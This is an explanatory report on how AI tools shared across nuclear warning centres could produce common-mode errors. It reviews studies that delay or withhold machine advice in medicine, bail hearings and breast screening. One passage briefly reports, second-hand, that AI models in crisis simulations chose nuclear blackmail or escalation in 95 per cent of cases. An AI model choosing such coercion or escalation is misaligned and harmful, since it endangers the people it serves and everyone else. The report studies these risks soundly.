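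Officers can find a shared fault by inspecting only a few detections. In three minutes, an officer who needs a minute to open and interpret each infrared image could check only three of the 2,200 missiles that Brzezinski heard about. But missiles from a simulation that has leaked into the live system produce no real heat, so three empty images would be strong evidence of a false alarm. This check works only if the images reach the officer by a route that the simulation has not contaminated.

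Senior officers depend mainly on what others tell them. A commander who asks "How confident are you?" may hear someone repeat the software's score. Asking "Which sensors have detected it, and who has looked at their data?" takes a few seconds longer and could reveal that everyone is relying on one source.

The planned fusion engine could also remove some of these opportunities. The Defense Innovation Unit wants it to send results directly to automated command systems as well as to operators' screens, and to support workflows that include an analyst, are supervised by a human, or are fully automated. Under full automation, other machines could act on an error before anyone saw it.

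### What the rules require

The United States has committed to keeping people in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. The broadest version of this commitment is in a 2022 United Nations working paper, quoted by Shanahan, in which the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. "Informing" can reasonably cover missile warning. However, the paper doesn't mention AI, and a similar promise in a draft American declaration on military AI does not appear in the final version.

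The U.S.–China statement of November 2024 is narrower. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). This does not cover the information used to make that decision.

Later talks have been broader but have added little detail. After President Trump met Xi in September 2026, the two governments issued accounts in which China affirmed that AI must stay under human control and the United States announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither arrangement includes enforcement or verification, according to War on the Rocks. The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had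 agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. He was summarising the talks in a television interview, so the exact terms are uncertain.

Russia took part in a three-way summit in Shenzhen that produced a pledge to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. Daily Pakistan's *Xi unites Trump, Putin on Nuclear Risk Talks at Shenzhen Summit* reports that the declaration set no timetable.

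American law is more specific about weapons and orders than about warning. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It names the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from commanders, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The last two concern orders and how people carry them out, but a false warning does its damage before the President gives an order. Later acts may have changed or added to this provision, since Congress passes a new authorisation act every year and was still settling the one for 2027 in November 2026.

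According to Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution in December 2025 calling for exclusive human control over nuclear command systems, and no nuclear-armed state supported it. Pravda.Ru is a weak source for the vote, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind don't bind governments in any case.

These commitments all call for a human decision, but not for independent sources. If one classifier mistook the pipeline fire for a missile, three centres accepted its label, and a president ordered a launch, people would have been involved at every stage, including the final decision. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. A requirement for independent sources could be one of them.

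Two older American practices come closer. One is confirming satellite detections by radar, which is called dual phenomenology. The other is SAC's rule after June 1980 that its duty officer normally compare NORAD's messages with direct sensor data. These practices protect against a shared fault only if people can see the two sources separately. If fusion software joins a satellite detection to an unrelated radar track, as in the pipeline case, one error may look like confirmation from two sensors.

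### The case for a shared picture

Command centres that share a picture can at least discuss the same event. If each had its own map, times and object numbers, officers could spend much of a three-minute assessment working out whether they were looking at the same missile. Shared software also lets each centre use sensors that it has no staff to monitor. Together, a faint satellite detection and an uncertain radar track can identify a missile that neither sensor would reveal alone.

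AI could even reduce some common-mode failures. Agahi suggests using it to look for unusual patterns in sensor readings that indicate a broken instrument. This could catch the drifting detector in the pipeline case. She also proposes comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles.

Removing false tracks would give officers more time for the detections that matter. The software may also reject real missiles, however, hiding them from every officer who relies on it. If a filter had an independent 1 per cent chance of missing each of 100 missiles, it would almost never miss the whole attack. But if all 100 were a new type with an unusual flight path, the filter might reject every one for the same reason.

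Earlier detection does not necessarily give analysts more time. Suppose better software detects a launch 20 seconds sooner. If the assessment teams must still report three minutes after the data arrive, the President gets all 20 seconds. If their deadline stays fixed at four minutes after launch, the teams get 11 per cent more time. A commander could use that time to protect one centre's separate look at the data, or lose it by demanding a faster answer.

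Faster tools may encourage faster decisions. Shanahan reports that General Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor at STRATCOM, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping the AI subordinate to humans. Some participants in the federation's workshop thought AI might give leaders more time to decide, while others feared that quick analysis would push them to decide sooner. Participants also noted that governments can create time in other ways, which may carry less risk. Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander* (2026) reports Correll's related warning that adversaries may use AI to speed up their targeting and leave less time for decisions.

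These benefits are a strong reason to share sensors and tracks, but a weaker reason to give every centre the same verdict, because officers can discuss a shared map without first seeing one program's judgment of what is on it.

### What workshops and simulations add

The Federation of American Scientists held its one-day workshop on 27 February 2025, with funding from the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce risks from AI. Thirty people attended from government, universities, think tanks, funders and the national security community. They discussed definitions, risky uses, human behaviour and China's approach. The discussions were unclassified and did not include tests of any tools.

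Participants treated early warning, like maintenance, as a relatively low-stakes use of AI and were more worried about planning, targeting and decision support. They were also less worried about AI output when people had time to check it. These views are hard to reconcile, because missile warning leaves less time for checking than almost any other task. Their lower concern about early warning seems to reflect the older, rule-based software used for it, but such software can still give every centre the same wrong answer.

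The participants also knew of no American process or metrics for judging proposals to add AI to nuclear command or comparing them with alternatives that don't use AI. A classified process might exist, but if people who work on the subject don't know of it, outside experts can't check whether it accounts for shared errors.

Pogrebna and Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, describe a crisis simulation run by the European Leadership Network, a group that works on European security. The players came from its network for younger professionals and included military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers. Each group worked through the same fictional nuclear crisis three times, using an early software prototype.

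In the first round, players had intelligence updates, diplomatic options and group discussion. The second round added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption. The third kept these and added AI warnings about where bias might affect a decision, but the warnings did not recommend a course of action. The simulation also included decision-support dashboards showing forecasts and threat warnings.

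When the AI's output matched a group's expectations, players tended to treat it as confirmation, and when it didn't, they were more likely to set it aside than investigate. "It confirmed what we were already thinking," one player said. Some drew confidence from the tool, while others complained that they didn't know what it was optimising for. In their later reflections, few groups identified a point at which users would stop to ask what the model assumed or how they might detect an error.

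Selective trust could make shared errors more likely during a crisis, because centres that read the same intelligence are likely to share an expectation. As an invented example, suppose each of three centres accepts a false attack report 20 per cent of the time when it isn't expecting an attack, and 80 per cent of the time when it is. If they decide independently, all three accept the report 0.8 per cent of the time when none expects an attack, and 51 per cent of the time when all do. Each centre is four times as likely to be wrong when it expects an attack, but the chance that all three are wrong is 64 times as high.

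Players also observed that decisions often depended more on who spoke confidently than on the data. In a warning conference, a confident first speaker could influence every centre that had not yet reported, even if the centres used different software.

The simulation can suggest such mechanisms but can't measure them. All groups played the rounds in the same order, so practice could explain any improvement in the third round. Pogrebna and Paul don't report whether the bias warnings improved decisions, and they say they didn't aim to evaluate a model's accuracy. Many of the reflections concern what real leaders might do. Members of each group also discussed the crisis together, so the exercise is more like a conference than several cells judging separately.

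In other simulations, AI models play the leaders. Pravda.Ru cites King's College London research in which advanced models resorted to nuclear blackmail or escalation in 95 per cent of simulated crises. The figure is second-hand, and even if it is accurate, it describes the actions models chose, so it can't show how officers would respond to a model's assessment. It would be more relevant to planning staffs, who might all receive similarly aggressive options if they used the same model.

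### How far laboratory results apply

Countries often test missiles, put satellites into orbit and fire missiles in conventional wars, so the military can measure how well software recognises a real launch. It can't measure how well software recognises a nuclear attack on North America, because there has never been one. Agahi makes a similar distinction when she argues that AI may detect launches well but lack the political and military context to judge whether one is a real threat. A tool with an excellent record of detecting launches could earn trust that it doesn't deserve when it is used to judge whether a launch is part of an attack.

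Officers with three minutes to decide may accept the machine assessment because they have no time to open the raw data, or doubt it because almost every alarming detection they have seen was harmless. The fingerprint examiners in Dror's experiment worked at the pace of ordinary casework, and the people in Horowitz and Kahn's survey had seconds but faced no consequences, so neither study's rates can be assumed to hold for warning crews.

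Secrecy prevents outsiders from measuring how often the tools and the officers are wrong on the same events. The Space Force could measure this by replaying stored detections through the old and new versions of FORGE and having officers judge a sample of them without the tools. The results would cover ordinary launches and false alarms, but not attacks.

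## Trials that delay or withhold the machine's assessment

Command centres can share a map of satellite detections and still control when each centre sees the software's assessment of them. In a judge-first design, reviewers commit to an answer before they see the assessment and may then revise their answer, while in a withholding design they never see the assessment.

In a judge-first design, reviewers record a judgment before seeing the machine's assessment, so the tool cannot influence that first judgment but can still help them revise it. This takes longer, and the revised answer may repeat the tool's error. Withholding the assessment entirely keeps the final answer free of the tool's influence as well, but reviewers lose any help the tool would have given.

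### Answering before seeing the machine assessment

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) explains that recording workers' answers before they see an AI's recommendation shows whether they then change their minds. If a worker sees the recommendation first and gives the same answer, nobody can tell whether it influenced them. In the experiment, workers judged images and then saw recommendations from an AI that was right 85 per cent of the time.

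Early studies suggested that people respond differently depending on whether they see an AI's advice before or after making their own judgment. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested procedures meant to make people think before accepting an AI's advice, including making their own choice first. They reported that such procedures can reduce overreliance (accepting wrong advice). *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders in medical imaging. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) cites that study as evidence that clinicians anchor on AI output when they see it before completing their own assessment.

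Everett and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 70 American doctors, who diagnosed up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Twenty-seven doctors could use the AI from the start. The other 43 first answered with ordinary reference sources, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, which compared its answers with theirs. These doctors could then revise their answers. The researchers kept and scored the first answers.

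Those first answers averaged 75 per cent, and the revised ones 82 per cent. Doctors who used the AI from the start averaged 85 per cent. The three-point difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. But the group that used the AI from the start scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, a statistically significant difference.

That result counts against judge-first designs only where the tool is better than its users. The AI alone averaged 87 per cent, so following it usually helped, and the trial did not separately measure what happened when it was wrong. After consulting the AI, doctors improved their diagnosis and next steps in 36 per cent of cases but made them worse in 8 per cent. No group revised its answers without the AI, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look.

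People can still abandon an answer after committing to it. Participants in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment often did so when a panel of AIs agreed on a wrong answer. With three advisers, accuracy still rose after the advice in most cases, so a supervisor who saw only the revised answers could not tell how many correct answers people had given up.

### Keeping the first answer

An organisation that discards the first answers keeps only ordinary aided judgments, plus any benefit from thinking first. Keeping both versions would expose some of the shared errors that revision hides. Suppose the cells in the three-cell example judge first, each initially errs on 40 per cent of the events the tool gets wrong, and they change an answer only to match the tool's. In about 70 per cent of their unanimous mistakes on those events, at least one cell would have started with the right answer.

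Finding those mistakes would still take work, because the cells would also correct their own errors. On almost a fifth of all events, at least one cell would change a wrong answer to a right one and all three would end up agreeing. Only about one in 65 events with a changed answer and a unanimous final verdict would be a shared mistake. That much checking may be acceptable afterwards, but not within a three-minute assessment. During the assessment, a commander could instead ask any cell that has changed its first answer what it saw in the data.

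The record also needs to show what each reviewer had seen. Simulations in *Recursive Organization Improvement* (Wang, 2026) show that two reviewers' agreement can look the same in public records whether they made the same error separately or one copied the other. A time stamp shows when a reviewer filed an opinion, but not whether they had already read someone else's. Logs of when each screen displayed the machine assessment would help show what reviewers had seen before filing.

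The machine's assessment can also lose its independence if the system sees the human's first. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but Amoei and colleagues noted that its answers still overlapped more with the doctor's when it had seen them. Such an instruction is therefore no substitute for saving the machine's assessment before the system receives the human one.

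### Hiding part of the machine's output

Organisations could hide a tool's output only when it is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested an ideal version of this. Clinicians decided on treatment in three cases alone and then in six with AI input. One group saw every prediction, while the other saw only the accurate ones and, in place of each inaccurate one, a message that the model deferred to them. Hiding the inaccurate predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives.

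A working tool would do worse, because it can only estimate which of its predictions are wrong. These clinicians may also have taken the deferral message as a sign that the case was normal, as Alberdi's readers seem to have done with unmarked mammograms. If so, sending the same deferral message to several cells could lead them all to miss the same event, even though none had seen a wrong verdict.

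Reviewers might instead receive the evidence a tool has gathered but not its conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), researchers combined an AI's ratings with those of people, relying on one or the other depending on the AI's confidence. The combination was right 91.3 per cent of the time when the people had evidence supplied by an AI, and 89.3 per cent when they worked unassisted. But the same omission can mislead everyone who reads the same selection of evidence, and average accuracy would not show how often that happened.

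### A second person instead of advice

Berger and colleagues simulated a tie-breaking design called the hybrid confirmation tree, which withholds the AI's answer from everyone. A second person decides only when the first person and the AI disagree, so at least one human always supports the final answer.

The tree outperformed ordinary AI advice by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points across the ten datasets, and by 4.45 points in the pooled data. Its advantage came entirely from cases where the AI was right, on which it did 10.4 points better than ordinary advice. It did 11.9 points worse on cases where the AI was wrong.

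The reason for this reversal lies in how each design handles disagreement:

| | People shown the AI's advice | Tiebreakers who had not seen it |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: chose the AI's answer | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: rejected the AI's answer | 80% | 47% |

Most of the 80 per cent reflects reluctance to switch answers rather than good judgment about bad advice. People whose first answer differed from the AI's usually kept their own, even when it was wrong and the AI's was right.

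A tiebreaker has no earlier answer to stick to, and cases that the AI gets wrong tend to be hard for people too. Suppose that the AI misclassifies an unusual mole that only three dermatologists in ten would classify correctly. If the first dermatologist is one of those three, showing them the AI's advice will probably do little harm, but a tiebreaker would have only a 30 per cent chance of classifying the mole correctly.

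The tree still does better on average because the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases. Its gain on those cases adds 0.77 × 10.4 = 8.0 percentage points overall, and its loss on the others subtracts 0.23 × 11.9 = 2.7 points. The net gain of 5.3 points is a little above the pooled estimate of 4.45, which comes from a separate statistical model. With the same gain and loss, the tree would lose its advantage if the AI were right less than about 53 per cent of the time. It would also lose its advantage if mistakes on cases the AI gets wrong did about three times as much harm as other mistakes, as they might for an organisation that fears one catastrophic error.

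The advantage of this design depends heavily on skill. The tree was 8 points more accurate than advice for the weakest third of people at the task, and 1.9 points more accurate for the strongest third. With a weak tiebreaker, it was 1 to 3.3 points less accurate than advice. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the best experts for ties, since most cases don't produce a tie.

Explaining the AI's advice did not usually close the gap. Across 16 conditions with explanations, the tree was better in 11, about the same in two and worse in three. The three where it did worse all involved spotting fake hotel reviews, which unaided people did correctly only 51 per cent of the time, so tie-breaking was close to chance.

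#### The cost of tiebreakers

The tree required a tiebreaker in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. It therefore used 1.22 to 1.49 human judgments per case, while the advice design used one. Part of its advantage may come from these extra judgments.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares the tree with a three-person majority vote. Across six datasets, the tree was up to 10 points more accurate than the vote and needed 28 to 44 per cent fewer human judgments. The paper's mathematical analysis shows that the benefit shrinks as people's and the machine's answers become more correlated. When everyone makes nearly the same decisions, the tree cannot beat both the majority vote and the machine alone. An audit of paired errors should therefore come before adopting the tree.

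In a warning centre, a tiebreaker who starts only after a disagreement could use up most of a three-minute assessment. Having a second analyst judge every event at the same time as the first would be faster, but it would no longer save labour.

#### Reconstructed pairings

Berger and colleagues built the tree from every possible pairing of people's unaided answers, so nobody in the ten datasets broke a tie. A real tiebreaker would know that a person and an AI had already disagreed, and might look more carefully or guess that the case was unusual. The first reviewer might also take less care, knowing that someone else would settle any disagreement.

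The studies also differed in the type of advice against which the tree was compared. In five of the source studies, people had already judged the same cases unaided, so the comparison was with a form of judge-first design. Committing to an answer first may have made them more reluctant to accept good advice. In the remaining studies, different people worked with and without advice, so Berger and colleagues had to use the difference between the groups to infer how often people switched answers. A trial that randomly assigned people to the tree, to judge-first advice or to advice from the start would separate these effects.

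### A risk score in half of a county's hearings

The best field evidence on withholding comes from a criminal court in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a court commissioner decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no payment, or to demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to score the risks that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula turns these scores into a recommendation.

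From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the county made the PSA available in a random half of eligible hearings. Court staff numbered the cases in order of arrival. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports that they provided a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the supporting history only if the last digit was even. Since the digit had nothing to do with the person arrested, the two groups of cases should have differed only by chance.

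*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from interim data. The researchers could calculate the PSA's recommendation even when nobody in court saw it, so they could compare it with the decisions in both groups. The percentages in the table are calculated from their counts.

| | PSA withheld | PSA available |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
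| Cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The PSA raised agreement by 5.6 points, removing a little under a fifth of the disagreements that occurred without it. It moved some decisions toward cash bail and others away from it, and these effects almost cancelled out, so an official who tracked only the overall rate of cash bail would have concluded that the PSA had no influence.

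*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results. The PSA's influence was clearer for people with high scores. Among those who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45 per cent received signature bonds when the PSA was available and 58 per cent when it was not. But the PSA made no significant difference to new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. For example, 28 per cent of people committed a new crime with the PSA and 27 per cent without it.

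Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations. The scores were poor at separating high-risk people from low-risk ones, and bail seems to have changed the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of those arrested. The trial shows that a tool can influence decisions without improving their results. It is weak evidence about how a highly accurate tool would perform.

The trial also does not isolate the effect of showing a score to the decision-maker alone. Prosecutors and defence lawyers received the PSA in the same hearings, so some of its influence may have come through their arguments. In a parallel trial in four Utah counties, judges decided from written files in an online system, and only some files included the PSA. This is closer to an analyst working at a screen, and it leaves fewer ways for a hidden score to reach the judge. *Triage Score* (2026) obtained the police affidavits and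 other material that the judges had read.

### Random withholding as an audit

An auditor can measure a tool's influence by withholding its output at random and comparing how often people agree with the tool when they can see its output and when they can't. The auditor doesn't need to know which decisions were right, so the method is unusually well suited to missile warning, where the outcomes of real attacks are unavailable. If the 1,544 routine display conferences of 1979 had involved such a tool, and one command post had worked without its output in a random half of them, an auditor could have estimated the change in agreement to within about 4 or 5 percentage points from that year's data. This assumes that agreement varied as much as it did in Dane County.

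Random assignment can also show whether decisions improve even when some outcomes are missing. In Dane County, nobody could know whether a person who received cash bail would have behaved well on a signature bond. Let B be the unknown number of people in each group who would have behaved well on a signature bond. The number who received cash bail unnecessarily is B minus the number who received a signature bond and behaved well, which the court can count. Random assignment makes B the same in both groups, apart from chance, so B cancels when a researcher subtracts one group's result from the other's. Ben-Michael and colleagues then added the other kind of error, people who received signature bonds and did not behave well, to compare the two groups' total error rates without knowing either total. They found no significant improvement from the PSA.

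A warning centre could run such an audit by withholding the tool's output from one randomly chosen cell per event while the other cells still receive it. This would also give the centre an unaided opinion on every event. The audit would measure the tool's influence only for the kinds of events that occur during it, so a small effect on routine rocket tests would be weak evidence that the effect would also be small for an apparent attack in a crisis.

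People may carry what they learned from using a tool into later work without it. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which medical trainees who had AI help with their first 15 scans did better on the next 15, without help, than trainees who had never had it. If an audit switches the same person between aided and unaided cases, such learning makes the two kinds of decision more alike, so the audit understates the tool's influence.

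Withholding may also change how people treat the tool when it returns. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) tests this directly. Participants commit to an answer on each of eight tasks. For some participants, the AI gives no advice on two of the early tasks, and the researchers then observe how readily they accept its advice on the last two. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulations based on the Dane County data to examine how a trial's design changes the effect that researchers measure. One precaution is to keep some analysts permanently unaided as a second comparison group.

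Dane County stopped withholding the PSA when the trial ended. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that the county would print it for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020, four years before the final summary reported no improvement in outcomes. The change also ended the comparison that would have shown whether commissioners came to rely on the PSA more or less as they got used to it.

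### Groups with, without and partly with the tool

Testing whether one unaided cell prevents common-mode failure would require comparing groups in which all, some, or none of the members have the tool. No published trial appears to have done this with human reviewers, although one may exist in a field that uses other terms for such groups.

The closest trial is by He and colleagues. At a teaching hospital in China, 336 trainees new to radiology classified the same 30 lung scans as cancerous or benign. The researchers randomly assigned them to have AI help during a short training workshop, during the task, during both or during neither. The AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans. The trainees worked separately, and the researchers later grouped their answers into simulated committees of three that decided by majority vote.

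| AI in training | AI during the task | One trainee right | Majority of three right | Majority right if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| Yes | No | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| No | Yes | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| Yes | Yes | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

Sharing the AI tool during the task made trainees' errors less correlated. Among trainees who never had AI help, the majority answer was 5.1 points less accurate than it would have been if their errors had been independent. Among those who had AI only during the task, the gap was 2.3 points. When an unaided trainee got a scan wrong, on average 57 per cent of the others in the group did too, although only 32 per cent of all the group's answers were wrong. For trainees with AI during the task, the figures were 31 and 25 per cent.

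This is the strongest evidence so far against the assumption that a shared tool always increases error correlation. The unaided trainees already made many of the same mistakes, and the AI seems to have corrected more shared mistakes than it introduced. It introduced few because the trainees followed only a third of its wrong classifications. In Strigini and colleagues' terms, the importance of the machine, t, was about 0.1, compared with 0.6 for inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment. However, the estimate depends on only five scans, and trainees who trusted the tool more might have produced the opposite result.

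Trainees who had AI help only in the workshop became more accurate, but their committees fell 6.4 points short of independence, slightly more than committees whose members never had AI help. If this holds elsewhere, withholding a tool from analysts who trained with it may not make them fully independent, and an unaided cell might also need separate training.

He and colleagues drew each committee from a single group, so none mixed aided and unaided trainees. Everyone judged the same scans, so the existing data would be enough to simulate mixed committees. Including an unaided trainee might not help in this case. If the errors were independent, two trainees with AI during the task and one who never had it would reach a correct majority 82.1 per cent of the time, compared with 84.9 per cent for three with AI. The third vote matters only when the other two trainees disagree, so the unaided trainee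 would improve the committee only by being right on those scans more often than a third trainee with AI.

A newer experiment, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), has the same gap. Participants reviewed court cases in which a plaintiff wins because the defendant did not respond. Those who had an AI assistant's recommendations worked in a separate room from those who did not. Each person had 10 minutes for each of 12 cases. When time ran out, the software marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied. This rule could itself cause shared errors, because all the reviewers who run out of time on a difficult case give the same answer, with or without the assistant.

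The missing experiment would randomly assign analysts to groups of three in which nobody, everybody, or two of the three had the tool. In a fourth condition, everyone could get the tool after recording a first answer. All the analysts would judge the same events without conferring. The researchers would choose at random which events the tool got wrong, as Skitka did, so that these were no harder than the rest. The tool's errors would include both missed attacks and false alarms. The researchers would count how often all three members of a group were wrong, how often the majority was wrong, and how often the members disagreed.

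Such an experiment would have to be large because the tool's errors must be rare. In the three-cell example, three aided cells are all wrong on 21.6 per cent of the events the tool gets wrong. Replacing one with an unaided cell that errs on 40 per cent of those events reduces this to 14.4 per cent. If each group encountered one planted error, researchers would need about 440 groups of three in each arrangement to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. That is about 1,300 people per arrangement, each judging 50 events if one event in 50 carries an error.

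Researchers could use fewer participants by recruiting individuals and combining their answers into groups afterwards, as He and colleagues did, because each person could count towards many groups. They would still need some real groups to test for social loafing. An unaided analyst who knows that two colleagues have good software may try less hard, and aided analysts may check the tool less carefully if they expect the unaided one to catch its mistakes.

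## How screening programmes, crime laboratories and agencies hide machine output from some staff

Breast-screening programmes have tried hiding AI results in hundreds of thousands of real cases. A hospital that adds AI to double reading has to decide whether and when the readers and the arbitrators each see its result.

### When radiologists see the AI's result

ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in Stockholm, kept the AI's result from both readers. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports that two radiologists and an AI each assessed every mammogram separately. If any of the three suspected cancer, two radiologists discussed the case and decided whether to recall the woman. They saw the AI's scores and the outlines it had drawn only at this stage.

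Two radiologists and the AI all assessed every woman, so the researchers could compare different pairs of readers. One radiologist and the AI found slightly more cancers than two radiologists, with half the human readings but more disagreements to settle. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues put the increase in arbitration at 38 per cent in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026). The trial can't show how two radiologists would have done without AI, because the AI's scores informed every discussion.

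MASAI, a randomised trial in the Swedish screening programme, compared AI-supported reading with ordinary double reading. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. Radiologists also used the AI's output to support their decisions, so MASAI tested the effect of sharing that output more than the effect of hiding it. AI-supported reading reduced the reading workload by 44 per cent.

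In Germany's PRAIM study, radiologists at 12 sites chose for each examination whether to use a viewer with AI. A reader who didn't use the viewer could not see the AI's result. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that only one of the two readers used the viewer for 152,970 women, both did for 107,769, and neither did for 201,079.

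The viewer tagged more than half of examinations "normal" before anyone read them. If the AI found an examination highly suspicious, the viewer showed nothing unless the radiologist called it normal, and then displayed an alert marking the suspicious area. Only the alert was therefore a judge-first design. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

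| Programme | Women | When radiologists saw the AI's result | Cancers found per 1,000 women, with AI and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD | 55,581 | Only when settling a case that a reader had flagged | 4.7 and 4.5 |
| MASAI | About 106,000 | While reading | 6.4 and 5.0 |
| PRAIM | 461,818 | "Normal" tag before reading, alert after a first verdict | 6.7 and 5.7 |

ScreenTrustCAD's rates compare one radiologist plus the AI with two radiologists. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted PRAIM's rates for differences between the groups, but adjustment protects against bias less well than MASAI's random assignment. The programmes also screened different women, so the table can't show which way of revealing the AI's result works best.

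### What the trials imply about shared misses

None of these studies was designed to measure error correlation, but ScreenTrustCAD's counts allow a rough check. The trial found 269 cancers, each flagged by at least one of three readers (two radiologists and an AI). The AI missed 23 of them, neither radiologist flagged another 19, and the AI and at least one radiologist flagged the remaining 227. If the AI's misses were independent of the radiologists', all three readers would have missed only about two more cancers (23 × 19 / 227).

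The true number is probably far higher, because the trial gave further tests only to women whom someone had flagged. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) reports that screening at another Stockholm hospital caught 61 per cent of the cancers diagnosed within two years of a mammogram. If the two radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD did equally well, the 250 cancers they found would be part of a total of about 410, of which roughly 140 went undetected. Some of those would have been too small to see at the time, so not all were mistakes.

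A Norwegian comparison of two versions of the AI model used in MASAI gives more direct evidence that people and software miss the same tumours. The older version gave its highest score to 87.1 per cent of cancers found by screening but only 45.0 per cent of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screen and the next one. The newer version did so for 93.5 and 44.5 per cent. The update made the AI better at recognising cancers that radiologists were already finding, but not those they had missed. An organisation that judged the update by its average performance would overestimate its value as a check on staff.

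In MASAI, an interval cancer is one that the AI and radiologists together failed to catch. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the AI group had 12 per cent fewer of them in results published in January 2026, though the difference was not statistically significant. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 6.7 percentage points higher in the AI group. Sharing the tool therefore does not seem to have increased joint misses overall. The remaining misses might still have become more concentrated among cancers that the AI scored low, which the investigators could check by sorting the misses by score.

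PRAIM contains a possible sign of omission errors. Among examinations that the AI tagged "normal", radiologists found 12.9 cancers per 100,000 when at least one reader used the AI viewer and 23.3 when neither did. Readers who used the viewer spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. But the comparison of cancer rates is based on only 45 cancers, and radiologists chose which examinations to read with the viewer. The AI group also recalled a slightly higher share of women whose examinations were tagged "normal" than the other group did, so its readers were not simply accepting the tag.

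The closest test of keeping some analysts unaided would compare women for whom only one reader used the viewer with women for whom both did. If unaided readers catch cancers that the AI tags as normal, pairs with one unaided reader should find more of those cancers. Eisemann and colleagues combine the two groups in their main results.

### Second readers who know the first opinion

Some hospitals let the second reader see the first reader's decision. Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm is one, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. Sossavi and colleagues studied this arrangement by varying whether the first opinion came from a radiologist or an AI.

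Four radiologists acted as second readers of mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first opinion, shown as boxes on the images, came at random from the AI or one of five other radiologists. In a random half of cases, the second reader learned whether the opinion came from a person or the AI. Second readers could accept, reject or add to the boxes, and their decision was final.

Final decisions were correct 80.8 per cent of the time when the AI gave the first opinion and 85.0 per cent when a human did. But after adjusting for the accuracy of the first opinion, the odds of a correct final decision (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 2.14 times as high when the AI went first.

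Both results can be true because the AI left more mistakes to correct. Alone, it was right 74.0 per cent of the time, compared with 84.5 per cent for the human first readers, so out of 1,000 first opinions the AI would get 260 wrong and the humans 155. If a second reader corrected a third of the human mistakes, doubling the odds of correction would mean correcting half of the AI's, which would leave 130 AI mistakes and about 103 human ones. The actual final accuracies correspond to 192 mistakes per 1,000 with the AI and 150 with the human first readers. These totals are higher than in the example partly because second readers also overturned some correct opinions.

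Most of the AI's extra mistakes were false alarms. The researchers had set its threshold to find about as many cancers as the human first readers, and at that setting it marked more healthy tissue than they did. Second readers rejected 63 per cent of its false marks on large harmless calcium deposits but only 21 per cent of those on harmless masses. They seem to have been good at recognising particular kinds of AI mistake, and a briefing on the tool's common failures may have helped.

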